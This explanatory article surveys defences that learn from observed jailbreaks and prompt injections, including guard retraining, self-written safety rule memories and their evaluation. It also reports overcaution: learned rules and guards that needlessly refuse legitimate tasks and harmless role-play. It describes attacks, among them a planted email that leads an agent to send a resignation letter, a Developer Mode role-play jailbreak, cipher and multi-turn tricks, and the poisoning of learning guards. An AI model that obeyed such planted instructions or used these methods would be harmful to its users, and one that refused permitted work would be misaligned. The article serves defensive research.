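# Defences that learn from observed attacks, and the stability of continual adaptation

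## What a defence that learns from attacks does

A learning defence protects an AI system and changes repeatedly in response to the attacks it has met. The defence may be a filter in front of a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers), a list of written safety rules, or the language model itself. Each change, called an update, may be new weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), a new rule, a new example or a new threshold. Spam filter operators have worked this way for more than twenty years.

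Language models do not learn from attacks by default. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of systems that change with use, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note that a deployed model's weights do not change by themselves with new interactions. An attack that works on a model will therefore keep working unless somebody intervenes.

### Attacks and guards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train an AI homework tutor not to write graded essays. A pupil jailbreaks the tutor if she gets it to write her essay by claiming to be the teacher and saying she needs a sample answer.

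In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The target is an agent, a model that can take actions such as opening web pages or sending mail, and the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and follows its instructions. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the fact that these models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

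Many systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the inputs or outputs of the protected model. A guard placed in front of the tutor might score how likely each message is to be a request for a finished essay, and block any message that scores above a threshold. NIST cautions that attackers can target these classifiers too, and that a guard may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

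An adaptive attacker sees how the defence responds and changes the attack to suit. For example, the pupil whose "teacher" message the guard blocked now writes one line of her own and asks the tutor to improve it. If the tutor gives her a paragraph, she asks for another.

### Why a fixed defence weakens

An attacker learns from every attempt, including the failures, because each refusal narrows down what the guard reacts to, while a fixed guard learns nothing. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a growing imbalance and reports tests in which two fixed guards let through more than a third of attacks once the attacker adapted. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) also argues that current safety mechanisms do not accumulate experience. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attackers broke many published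 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

A defence that stops most single attempts can still fail often against an attacker who keeps trying. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, collected developers' own figures on prompt injection for models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attack success rates were falling slightly, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate on each would be enough to produce that figure. An attacker who adapts should do better on later attempts, so the first could succeed less than 7% of the time.

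*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) argues that developers cannot list every attack in advance and train against all of them, because the ways an agent can fail are open-ended and a defence that covers the known patterns may still fail on an unseen one. Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes misbehave, and design the system to limit the damage. NIST describes designs of this kind, which treat any model with access to sensitive data as one that may leak it. Such limits do not depend on recognising an attack, so a learning defence is best treated as one layer among several.

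### The precedent of spam

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe the same problem in email. The standard spam filters of the time used naive Bayes, which adds up how strongly each word in a message indicates spam. They worked well until spammers padded their messages with innocent words and broke up the suspicious ones with punctuation. Filter makers adjusted, and spammers changed tactics again. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same cycle in intrusion detection, where attackers find ways around the defences that network operators put up against older attacks. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper of the same name, gives an example from banking, where fraudsters find that one huge transaction attracts attention and switch to frequent small ones.

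Methods already existed for data that drift over time. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spam is peculiar because it changes in response to improvements in the filter, which these methods don't account for.

They therefore treated the contest as a game between two players with separate payoffs. The spammer gains ΔU when a message that the filter would otherwise have caught gets through, and loses W(x, x′) by changing message x into x′. Altering the message is worthwhile only when W(x, x′) < ΔU, because an advertisement that has been changed too much no longer sells anything. In the simplest experiment, a message that got through was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, which allowed up to 20 extra words. The filter's penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10, 100 or 1,000 times its penalty for missing spam.

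On a collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages, with the lowest of those penalties, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. A filter that computed the spammer's best reply in advance missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

That last result overstates how well the filter would do, because Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not expect the filter to anticipate him. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* objects to the assumption of an all-knowing attacker, but it gives efficient procedures by which an attacker without that knowledge can still learn enough about simple filters to get past them.

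Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns. When the spammer could only add words, the contest never settled, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer padded messages with the most innocent-looking words. After the filter retrained on those messages, the words no longer looked innocent, so the spammer dropped them, and the next retraining made them look innocent again. The cycle repeated even though each update was a sensible reply to the latest attack.

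### The six steps of an update

Current learning defences differ a good deal in their machinery, but it helps to divide the work of an update into six steps.

1. Notice an attack. Operators can find attacks in their logs of user activity, or go looking for them. OpenAI trained an automated attacker against the browser agent in Atlas, its web browser, in order to find prompt injections before outsiders used them.

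2. Label it. Somebody has to decide afterwards whether the interaction was harmful. This is the job of the judge, which may be a person or another model. Le and colleagues assume that no true labels exist once a system is in use, so that the judge's verdict on the agent's own record is all there is to learn from. A mistake here carries through every later step.

3. Generalise from it. A rule against the pupil's exact sentence would stop one sentence. A rule that an unverified claim to be a teacher does not unlock essays would stop many. It would also turn away real teachers, and *Membrane* (2026) warns of just this: a guard whose memory holds only attacks tends to block harmless requests that resemble them.

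4. Change the defence, by retraining the filter, writing the rule or training the protected model.

5. Test the change. The original attack should now fail, and so should variants of it and held-out attacks, meaning attacks that the developer kept out of training to see whether protection generalises. Older attacks and ordinary requests belong in the test as well. NIST adds that any such evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may go out of date when new attacks appear.

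6. Release it, to everybody or to a few users first, with a way to perform a rollback, which means withdrawing the update and restoring the previous version.

Some systems don't separate these steps. In the loop of Le and colleagues, the system writes a rule after one harmful episode and can use it in the next without a separate test first. The formal model of a self-changing agent by Chen and colleagues separates proposing an update from adopting it, and includes "no update" as an option. That option is easy to overlook in a system built to react. A single odd request may be a new attack or a badly phrased question, and waiting for a second case risks little if the potential harm is small.

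### What changes, and how often

A filter is probably the least disruptive part for a developer to change, because the protected model stays the same. *Rapid Response* (2024), for example, retrained a guard model on a few examples of each new jailbreak. A safety memory is a store of written rules or examples that the defence consults and adds to without changing model weights. People can read its entries and delete bad ones. Training the protected model is the deepest change. OpenAI trains new versions of its browser agent against attacks that currently succeed, to make resistance part of the model, but the same weights also produce all of the agent's ordinary work.

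OpenAI's December 2025 update combined several of these. After the company's automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI released a newly trained agent with stronger safeguards around it. The company also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives.

The pace of adaptation can vary just as widely. Within one conversation, a guard could lower its blocking threshold after several suspicious messages and restore it when the conversation ends. A safety memory can grow after every harmful episode. An operator might retrain a filter daily on the previous day's attacks, and a developer might retrain the protected model only for each release. A mistaken threshold change affects one user for a few minutes, while a mistake in a released model affects everybody who uses it until the next version or a rollback.

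### Measuring the gain and the cost

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. It cannot be the only measure, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Le and colleagues therefore define the problem as minimising the share of harmful episodes while keeping the agent's success rate at legitimate tasks at or above (1 − δ)U₀. Here U₀ is that success rate with no defence and no attack, and δ is the largest relative loss the operator will accept.

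The usual measure of a defence's effect on legitimate users is the false refusal rate, the share of legitimate requests that the defence blocks or the model declines. Small changes in this rate matter more than they seem to, because attacks are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. An update cuts the attack success rate from 50% to 5% and raises the false refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points.

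| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per day | 50 | 5 | 45 fewer |
| Refusals of legitimate requests per day | whatever the service had | 0.1 points higher | about 1,000 more |

The update refuses about 22 more legitimate requests for each attack it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate email as at least ten times as bad as letting spam through, and by that standard the update would do far more harm than good. If each of the 45 attacks would have emptied a bank account, most operators would accept the extra refusals. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all requests that are attacks. With 10,000 attacks a day instead of 100, the same update would stop 4,500 of them for slightly fewer than 1,000 extra refusals.

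The update produces roughly 1,045 additional failures and refusals each day, and fewer than one in twenty of them involves an attack. If the judge treated each one as a new example of an attack, the next update would learn mostly from innocent users.

Two more measures, forgetting and response delay, concern time. Forgetting is the loss of protection against earlier attacks when an update trains the defence on new ones. If an old jailbreak worked 5% of the time before an update and works 20% of the time after it, forgetting for that jailbreak is 15 percentage points. Response delay is the time between an attack's first success and the release of an update that stops it. In the illustrative service, each day of delay allows 45 avoidable successes, and each day of delay in withdrawing a faulty update would cause 1,000 needless refusals.

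### What counts as stable

Here, a learning defence is stable if each update keeps the protection that earlier updates gave, leaves ordinary behaviour intact, and gives outsiders no way to steer what the defence learns. The last condition applies only to defences that learn. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, recount a case in which attackers fed a learning spam filter misleading mail until it blocked legitimate messages and became useless.

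A defence can change every day for years and still be stable. A defence that never changes meets all of these conditions trivially, but adaptive attackers still get through it. Stability is therefore useful only if the response delay is also short enough to make a difference.

Checking each update only against the one before is also not enough. Suppose the illustrative service accepts any update that raises the false refusal rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Twenty such updates could add two percentage points, or about 20,000 more wrongly refused requests a day. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that updates that each look acceptable locally can add up to drift, so evaluators have to track safety across the whole sequence. In practice, that means comparing every new version with a fixed early version as well as its predecessor, and keeping old attacks to run again.

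## Retraining a filter on a few observed attacks

A guard model is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so a developer can retrain it often. Guards need this retraining because disguised requests can get past them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, 100 harmful requests in plain language, and it blocked 72. When they disguised the same requests in three ways, it blocked 50, 20 and 12.

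For language models, the idea of closing such gaps soon after they are first seen goes back to *Rapid Response*, a paper Alwin Peng and four colleagues published in November 2024. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best fixed defences within hours of release, so the paper proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a handful, try to block the whole class.

### The procedure

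The developer begins with a few successful jailbreaks. A language model writes variants of them by summarising the strategy behind an example and applying it to a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues, who call this step proliferation, generated about 1,000 variants for each strategy. The developer updates the defence with the observed jailbreaks, the variants and ordinary requests, then resets the threshold above which it blocks a message.

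Suppose the one observed jailbreak of the homework tutor is a pupil who claims to be a teacher and asks for a sample essay on *Macbeth*. A guard trained on that message alone could learn to block messages about *Macbeth*. If the variants ask for essays on volcanoes, the French Revolution and hundreds of other subjects, the main thing they share is the claim to be a teacher, so the guard is more likely to learn to detect that claim. The ordinary requests in the training set should include some from real teachers.

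The threshold reset needs a little notation. Let g(x) be the guard's score for message x before retraining, and τ the threshold. After retraining, the scores become g′(x), and the developer chooses a new threshold τ′ so that, for legitimate messages,

P(g′(x) > τ′) = P(g(x) > τ).

If the old guard blocked 10 of 1,000 harmless sample messages, the developer ranks the same 1,000 by their new scores and sets τ′ just below the tenth highest. Without this step, the retrained guard would probably block too many harmless messages, since attacks made up half of its training set but are rare in real traffic. Resetting the threshold also makes before-and-after comparisons of attack success fairer.

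Peng and colleagues reset the threshold on the training data. The guard has already learned to give the harmless messages in that data low scores, so it may well give higher scores to harmless messages it has never seen. In their tests, refusals rose a little after the update.

### Five defences compared

To test the procedure, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench with six jailbreak strategies:

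- rewriting a refused request until it works
- hiding it inside another task
- persuading the model to add a warning instead of refusing
- filling the prompt with examples of a model complying
- approaching the subject gradually over several turns
- writing in cipher

The targets were three language models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B), each behind the same guard, Llama Guard 2.

The researchers also prepared an altered version of each strategy to use as a held-out attack. For example, the altered cipher attack used a different code, and the altered gradual approach encoded the user's messages. Harmless requests came from WildChat, a collection of real user messages to ChatGPT.

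The five defences all learned from the same observed jailbreaks and variants.

| Defence | What the update adds | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | A model writes search patterns that match the attacks and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts | Very good on the same strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuned guard | New guard weights | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
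| Classifier on embeddings | A simple classifier that reads each prompt as a list of numbers representing its meaning | Lost much of its protection on altered attacks |
| Examples in the guard's prompt | The five stored attacks most similar to the new message | Held up better on altered attacks than patterns or embeddings did |
| Defensive suffix | A reminder of the model's principles, attached to the user's message | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the originals |

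Fine-tuning the guard after observing one example of each strategy cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. These are relative reductions, so a service that had suffered 50 successful attacks a day would still have about one every five days if attackers kept to the same strategies, and about three a day if they switched to the altered ones.

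Text patterns also did well at first, cutting attack success more than fifteenfold after a single example. They did worse on altered attacks, probably because they match specific strings of characters, which an attacker can change while keeping the same strategy. For example, a pattern that catches messages in one encoding won't match a message in another. A fine-tuned language model can learn features that remain after such changes, such as the presence of encoded text where a question would normally be.

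The held-out attacks were still easier to defend against than a real opponent's would be. Peng and colleagues fixed the alterations in advance, and no attacker observed the updated guard and searched for attacks it now missed. They acknowledge that someone who knows the method might design attacks around it. The 93.6% therefore measures generalisation to nearby variants and is weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an adaptive attacker.

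The low refusal rate also needs a caveat. The guard was trained on harmless WildChat messages and tested for refusals on WildChat, so its familiarity with that collection may explain part of the good result. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reassurance. It later applied the procedure to a newer guard, Llama Guard 4, and measured false alarms on four sets of harmless requests, two of them from outside WildChat. Between 0.8% and 3.2% of the requests set off the guard. At a million requests a day, even the lower figure would mean about 8,000 refusals, though the guard might have refused some of these before retraining too.

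### Why the number of variants mattered

Peng and colleagues gave the defence only one observed jailbreak per strategy and tested different numbers of variants. With no variants, the fine-tuned guard let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over original and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it let through about 1.3%. The researchers kept the amount of training data constant by repeating examples until the set reached full size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

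They also tried different models for writing the variants, ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut attack success by about 40%, while increasing the number of variants from zero to 1,000 cut it by almost 90%. The results did not improve steadily with each stronger model, and the other four defences gained very little from using a stronger one.

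This makes sense if the model writing the variants mainly has to change an attack's subject while preserving its strategy. A modest model can often copy an attack's structure, and a stronger one may refuse or write in a style unlike the original attacker's. Peng and colleagues also found that the guard improved even though many variants failed to carry over the strategy or the request.

Even a thousand variants won't help if the generating model is too weak to write the attack at all. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that their commercial guard system twice failed to learn an attack that used a language with little training text. They blame the generating models' poor command of that language.

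### Recognising a successful attack afterwards

The procedure depends on the developer being able to tell afterwards which interactions were successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues argue that this is easier than stopping them in real time. A service that streams its answers word by word has no time for a slow check, but it can run one later or ask a person to review the interaction. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) relies on a similar claim, that detecting a jailbreak is easier than defending against it, and uses the detected attacks to train the protected model itself.

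The assumption holds by construction in the benchmark, which treated a Llama judge's verdicts as the truth. The defence therefore never learned from a wrong label or missed an attack it should have learned from.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test. Its method, active monitoring, starts with conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. It separates the disguise from the request inside it, attaches the same disguise to ten other harmful requests, and sends the resulting prompts to a small language model. If the answers include at least five different kinds of harm, the disguise counts as a general-purpose jailbreak.

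Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 1%. It also found some machine-generated attacks that the researchers' trained detector missed, of a kind absent from that detector's training data. These findings support the assumption for reusable jailbreaks with openly harmful results. But in a service with a million requests and 50 successful attacks a day, the method would find about 48 attacks and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent conversations. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible threats for human analysts, and doubt that it is accurate enough for automatic retraining.

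Some successful attacks leave no obvious trace in the answer. An essay on *Macbeth* looks the same whether a teacher or a pupil asked for it, so a judge who reads only the essay cannot tell that the pupil's trick worked. The developer would need other evidence, such as the account's history or a complaint from the school.

Piet and colleagues also tried retraining a detector on its own labels, without a separate judge. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023, in chronological order. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over the following nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels, without new human labels, cut misses from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

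That works because jailbreaks in this collection changed gradually, so each week's new ones resembled something the detector already caught. When a completely new kind gets past the detector, it enters the next training set labelled "harmless", and retraining can reinforce the mistake. The study also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to get around it.

### When a late response still helps

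A defence that learns from successful attacks lets at least one through, and usually more. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the first successful attacks do. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response alone may not be enough if a single answer can enable a disaster. Rapid response suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs a long series of answers and an update can interrupt the series.

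Retraining after an attack works well for the homework tutor, because one essay written by the tutor does little harm and an update the next day stops the trick from spreading through the school. It works much less well for an agent with access to a bank account, since the first successful attack may empty the account.

What people first use a jailbreak for also matters. Peng and colleagues point out that many attackers might first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word. If developers are watching for trivial successes, they may be able to block the jailbreak before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks could have the same effect if most people who discover them mean no harm. A careful attacker would avoid alerting developers by testing privately or by saving the jailbreak for the dangerous request.

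### Treating unfamiliar inputs as attacks

Yang and colleagues (September 2025) try to shorten the wait by learning from suspicious inputs before anybody has confirmed an attack. AdaptiveGuard, their guard, is a small language model with 137 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 short harmless and harmful requests. It classifies each new message as safe or unsafe and measures how far the message is from anything in the guard's training data.

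For the measurement, the guard turns message x into a list of numbers f(x), taken from one of its inner layers. Safe training messages cluster around an average μ_safe and unsafe ones around μ_unsafe. The distance from x to cluster c is

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

where Σ describes how widely the training messages spread in each direction. This quantity, the Mahalanobis distance, counts a deviation as large if training messages rarely vary in that direction. The guard flags x as unfamiliar when the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, which Yang and colleagues set so that 99% of training messages fall below it. A flagged message resembles neither the known harmless requests nor the known harmful ones.

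Each time a message is flagged, the guard trains on it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. Peng and colleagues also used LoRA for their guard. Each update takes about 0.6 seconds. Yang and colleagues describe no judge checking the message before the update.

The paper's headline figure of 96% detection accuracy is an F1 score of 96.1%, which combines the share of attacks the guard flagged (95.5%) with the share of its flags that were attacks (96.8%). The second share depends heavily on the mix of messages in the test, which contained 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts. The published figures imply that the guard wrongly flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If it flagged harmless requests in the illustrative service at that rate, it would flag about 35,000 of them a day, along with 95 of the 100 attacks. Fewer than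 one in 300 flagged requests would then be an attack.

The two update steps reported for adaptation are a median over ten types of attack. For each type, the researchers started from the same version of the guard, trained it on flagged messages one at a time, and tested it after every update on 50 other messages of that type. The guard reached its best result after 2 to 38 updates, depending on the type. LlamaGuard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. Attacks built on a fixed template took the fewest updates, while encoded messages and translations into Zulu took many more. The guard's performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed in these runs. In a further test, the guard kept its updates from one type to the next, and it eventually blocked every test message of each type as it was trained on that type.

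The test made it easy to learn an attack in only two updates. Messages of one type shared a template or an encoding and differed mainly in the harmful request inside, and there were no altered versions like those in RapidResponseBench. The unfamiliar messages were also all attacks. A guard that learned to block everything in Zulu, including harmless messages, would have scored perfectly on the Zulu attack, and the ordinary prompts used to check for side effects would not have exposed the problem.

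Ming and colleagues later ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats from commercial traffic. Two were kinds of misinformation in ordinary wording, and the detector flagged none of it, so the guard never adapted to them. On the other four threats, it flagged between 20% and 60% of the messages. Ming and colleagues built a competing system, so their results call for some caution, but the two complete misses follow from AdaptiveGuard's design, because a detector of unusual inputs has no basis for flagging harmful content that looks like the rest of the traffic.

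### Rapid retraining in production

That competing system, SESG, is the most fully documented example so far of fast guard retraining in a commercial product. It has updated the guard at Sangfor, a Shenzhen company, since April 2026. Sangfor's security team supplies at least 30 examples of each new threat, drawn from customers and its own testing. The system also searches traffic for messages unlike the training data, but it reports them only when 30 or more form a cluster, and a person then decides whether the cluster is an attack. These checks take time, but they prevent one strange message from changing the guard.

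Several language models write about 4,000 training messages from the examples, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new disguise, the system puts ordinary requests in the same disguise so that the guard cannot treat the disguise alone as a sign of harm. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) do the same in *DARWIN* when they train a guard against automatically generated attacks. When the threat is a new harmful subject, the harmless messages are about that subject too. For example, a set that includes requests for gambling tips also includes requests for material that discourages gambling.

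The deployed guard then classifies each message eight times. The system keeps every message the guard ever got wrong or answered with low confidence, and a smaller sample of the rest. It retrains the guard from its original base model on everything kept so far. Results for two of the threats show why both halves of the data matter.

| Threat | Version of the guard | Harmful messages blocked | Harmless messages wrongly blocked |
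|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| | Retrained | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| | Retrained | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original guard already stopped nearly all the role-play attacks, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play. Training only on more attacks would not have fixed that.

Selecting messages mainly saves computing, since training on all 4,000 gave almost the same accuracy. Training only on the difficult ones made the guard clearly worse. The retrained guard also did well on three published attacks that the researchers reproduced separately, which suggests it had learned more than the habits of Sangfor's customers.

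One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. Those hours don't include the wait for 30 examples to appear. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, all except the attack in a language with little training text. Two of the authors work at Sangfor, and the team produced these figures itself, largely from the company's traffic. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't handle a jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation.

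According to Huang and colleagues, Anthropic has adopted the *Rapid Response* method in the safeguards for some of its models. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that periodically gathers newly published jailbreaks and research papers, so it can learn from attacks that nobody has yet tried on the service.

Ming and colleagues could have automated the last human step, confirming that a new threat is real, but they kept it because it makes the system harder to poison. Huang and colleagues showed that attackers who supply some of the observed jailbreaks can poison the retrained guard so that it blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through.

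## Writing new safety rules after each attack

A defence can learn from attacks by adding rules to a safety memory instead of retraining a guard. After an attack succeeds, a language model writes a rule against it in ordinary language. When a similar request arrives, the system adds the rule to the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers.

Self-Evolving Defense (SED), which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, gives its rules to the protected agent. Membrane, published in June 2026, gives its own rules to a guard model that checks requests first. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, from August 2026, also describes a memory of rules. Its system divides the defence among several agents, whereas Membrane leaves the final decision to a single guard.

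### From a successful attack to a rule

One attack in SED's published records was a request for a persuasive text claiming that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 US elections. It used a role-play in which the agent was in a "Developer Mode" with no content restrictions, and the agent wrote the text.

The judge then read the trajectory, which is the full record of the request, the agent's actions and its tools' outputs. It labelled the trajectory harmful and gave a diagnosis that identified what harm the agent had done, how the attack had misled it, and which passage showed this. SED's judge is the same language model as the agent, called separately with different instructions. When the judge finds no harm, SED stores nothing.

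A second component, the synthesiser, turned the diagnosis into a rule. Every SED rule has six parts. In shortened form, this one reads:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Developer-mode role-play jailbreak |
| Description | Stops the assistant from obeying a fictional mode that overrides its guidelines |
| Scope | Requests to drop the guidelines, adopt an unrestricted persona and produce content the assistant would normally refuse |
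| Detection conditions | An instruction to ignore safety rules; a persona without limits; a request for normally refused content |
| Response | Reject the role-play and the harmful content, but help with any harmless task inside it |
| Harm note | The agent accepted the role-play and wrote election disinformation |

The election appears only in the harm note, so the rule also covers the same trick on other subjects. For a prompt injection, the response part would be for the agent to ignore the planted instruction and carry on with the user's task.

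Next, an organiser files the rule in a tree, with general rules above specific ones. It compares the new rule's name with the stored names. If none is similar, the rule starts a new branch. Otherwise the organiser uses a language model to merge the rule with a near-duplicate, make it the parent of a narrower rule, or place it beside related rules and rewrite their parent to cover them all. The agent can receive parent rules as well as specific ones, so a parent may catch an attack variant that no specific rule covers.

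Finally, a retriever chooses rules for each new request. It gives rule p a score for request x:

s(x, p) = cos(φ(x), φ(p)).

Here φ turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. SED picks the three highest-scoring rules, with at most two from the same family, and adds their parents. The prompt also warns the agent that role-play or urgency is not in itself a reason to refuse. When Le and colleagues took a snapshot of the memory, SED had retrieved the Developer Mode rule 303 times and recorded 289 of those uses as successes.

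Retrieval is harder for prompt injections because the retriever works from the user's request before the agent acts. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the retriever has to find the rule about hidden instructions before the agent has opened the bill. In tests on business software, Le and colleagues had SED supply rules at every turn, which should help once the agent has started reading.

### Results on attacks

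Le and colleagues say they aim to minimise harmful episodes while keeping the loss of legitimate work within a limit. They compared SED with four existing defences. The table gives their results with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the protected model.

| Test | No defence | Best other defence | SED |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: prompt injections against an agent with tools | 49.0% | 3.7% | 0.42% |
| X-Teaming: adaptive jailbreaks over several turns | 50% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
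| AutoDAN-Turbo: adaptive jailbreaks with a growing library of strategies | 98% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| RedCode: risky code | 95.6% | 49.3% | 11.3% |
| AgentHarm: misuse in several steps (average harm score) | 42.6% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

SED started each test with an empty memory, so these figures include attacks that succeeded before it had any rules. In one run of AutoDAN-Turbo on 100 harmful requests, the attacker succeeded on 98 against the undefended model, typically on the third attempt. Against SED it succeeded on 10, and the median success took between 11 and 12 attempts.

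Repetition probably explains part of the AgentDojo result. The benchmark can plant the same malicious instruction in many different tasks, so a rule learned from the first successful attack is then tested on very similar ones. This realistically represents an attacker who reuses a working trick, but it is a weaker test of protection against new attacks. The two adaptive attackers are a more demanding test, though Le and colleagues limited the number of attempts.

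SED's advantage was also smaller on models that already resisted attacks better. The researchers ran both adaptive attackers against GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two newer open models. SED had the lowest attack success rate in all four comparisons, but in three of them it beat the best fixed defence by less than four percentage points. On Kimi K3, for example, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 10.4% of the time against SED and 12.2% against SafeHarbor, a guard with a fixed library of rules.

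Le and colleagues added SED's components one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Showing the agent similar past attacks, without any rules, cut X-Teaming's success rate from 50% to 19.7%. Turning the attacks into rules lowered it to 14%, and organising the rules in a tree lowered it to 7.8%. Most of the reduction therefore came from showing the agent past attacks, though the rules and the tree together cut the remaining success rate by more than half.

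GuardAgent, which checks each proposed action against a fixed specification, was also tested on the same underlying model, and X-Teaming still succeeded against it 47.4% of the time. Having a capable model look for harm therefore does not by itself explain SED's result.

Another experiment tested whether the memory needs to keep growing. X-Teaming's cumulative success rate against an undefended GLM-5.2 agent was 23.4%. It fell to 13.4% with rules learned only from the first 100 harmful requests, and to 9.4% with continued learning. An operator who is worried about bad updates could therefore freeze the memory after an initial period and keep about 70% of the reduction, at least until the attacks change.

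### The cost to legitimate work

On AgentHarm's legitimate tasks, the agent's average score fell from 67.3% without a defence to 63.1% with SED. Other tests showed little or no loss. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks with or without SED. When attackers had planted instructions, SED raised task completion from 44.4% to 87.9% because the instructions no longer distracted the agent from its task.

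A separate experiment helps explain the loss on AgentHarm. Le and colleagues froze the 14 rules that SED had written from 11 harmful episodes and gave them to the agent while it worked only on legitimate tasks. The agent's score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and the share of tasks it needlessly refused rose from zero to 5.1%. When SED kept learning during the legitimate tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%.

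The judge caused that further loss by labelling some legitimate tasks harmful. These tasks included a step that would look suspicious on its own, such as paying an investigator through a dark web site. SED wrote rules against them, and the rules then blocked similar tasks.

The learning loop has no good way to recover from this. SED's stated aim includes limiting lost utility, but the published algorithm never measures it. SED can add a rule after a successful attack, but when the agent refuses a legitimate request, the judge finds no harm and SED stores nothing.

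### Dependence on the judge's labels

Since SED learns only from episodes that the judge labels harmful, the judge largely determines what the rules will forbid. Another stored episode concerns an article arguing that foreign military intervention played a limited role in the Syrian civil war. The request for the article comes from HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests used in this test, and the judge labelled the article disinformation. But a broadly worded rule based on this episode could stop a student from getting help with one side of a history debate.

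In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found clearer mistakes when they gave SED legitimate tasks that touched on security, with no attacker involved. The judge sometimes marked an agent as harmful when it added a colleague to a workspace or summarised a restricted channel for somebody with permission to read it. Such a verdict can lead SED to write a restrictive rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

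Noor and Jiang also raise a question about SED's own results. AgentDojo includes a program that checks whether each attack succeeded. They say SED's released AgentDojo evaluation used this program to decide which episodes to learn from, and that a real deployment would have no such program. Le and colleagues, however, say that in their experiments SED updated its memory using only the judge's verdict, and that the judge never saw the benchmark's labels.

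Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The released code may differ from the code that produced the published figures, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. If the true labels decided what SED learned, its AgentDojo results are for a defence that never learns from a false alarm. That would make the figure for ordinary tasks in particular look better than it should, since needless rules come from false alarms.

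Noor and Jiang's own experiments used the judge's decisions instead of true labels, and the prompt injection they tested still failed in all 60 trials against SED. SED therefore seems to protect the agent even without true labels. In runs where SED had learned from one ordinary injection, the agent also completed all 50 of the legitimate tasks they checked. But this was a small test in a single workplace chat environment, and their main finding is that an attacker can induce SED to write over-broad rules. The dispute also concerns only AgentDojo and does not affect the results on adaptive jailbreaks.

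### Pairing what to block with what to allow

Membrane's memory is structured to limit needless refusals. Each entry, called a cell, contains conditions for blocking a request and a description of similar requests that the guard should allow.

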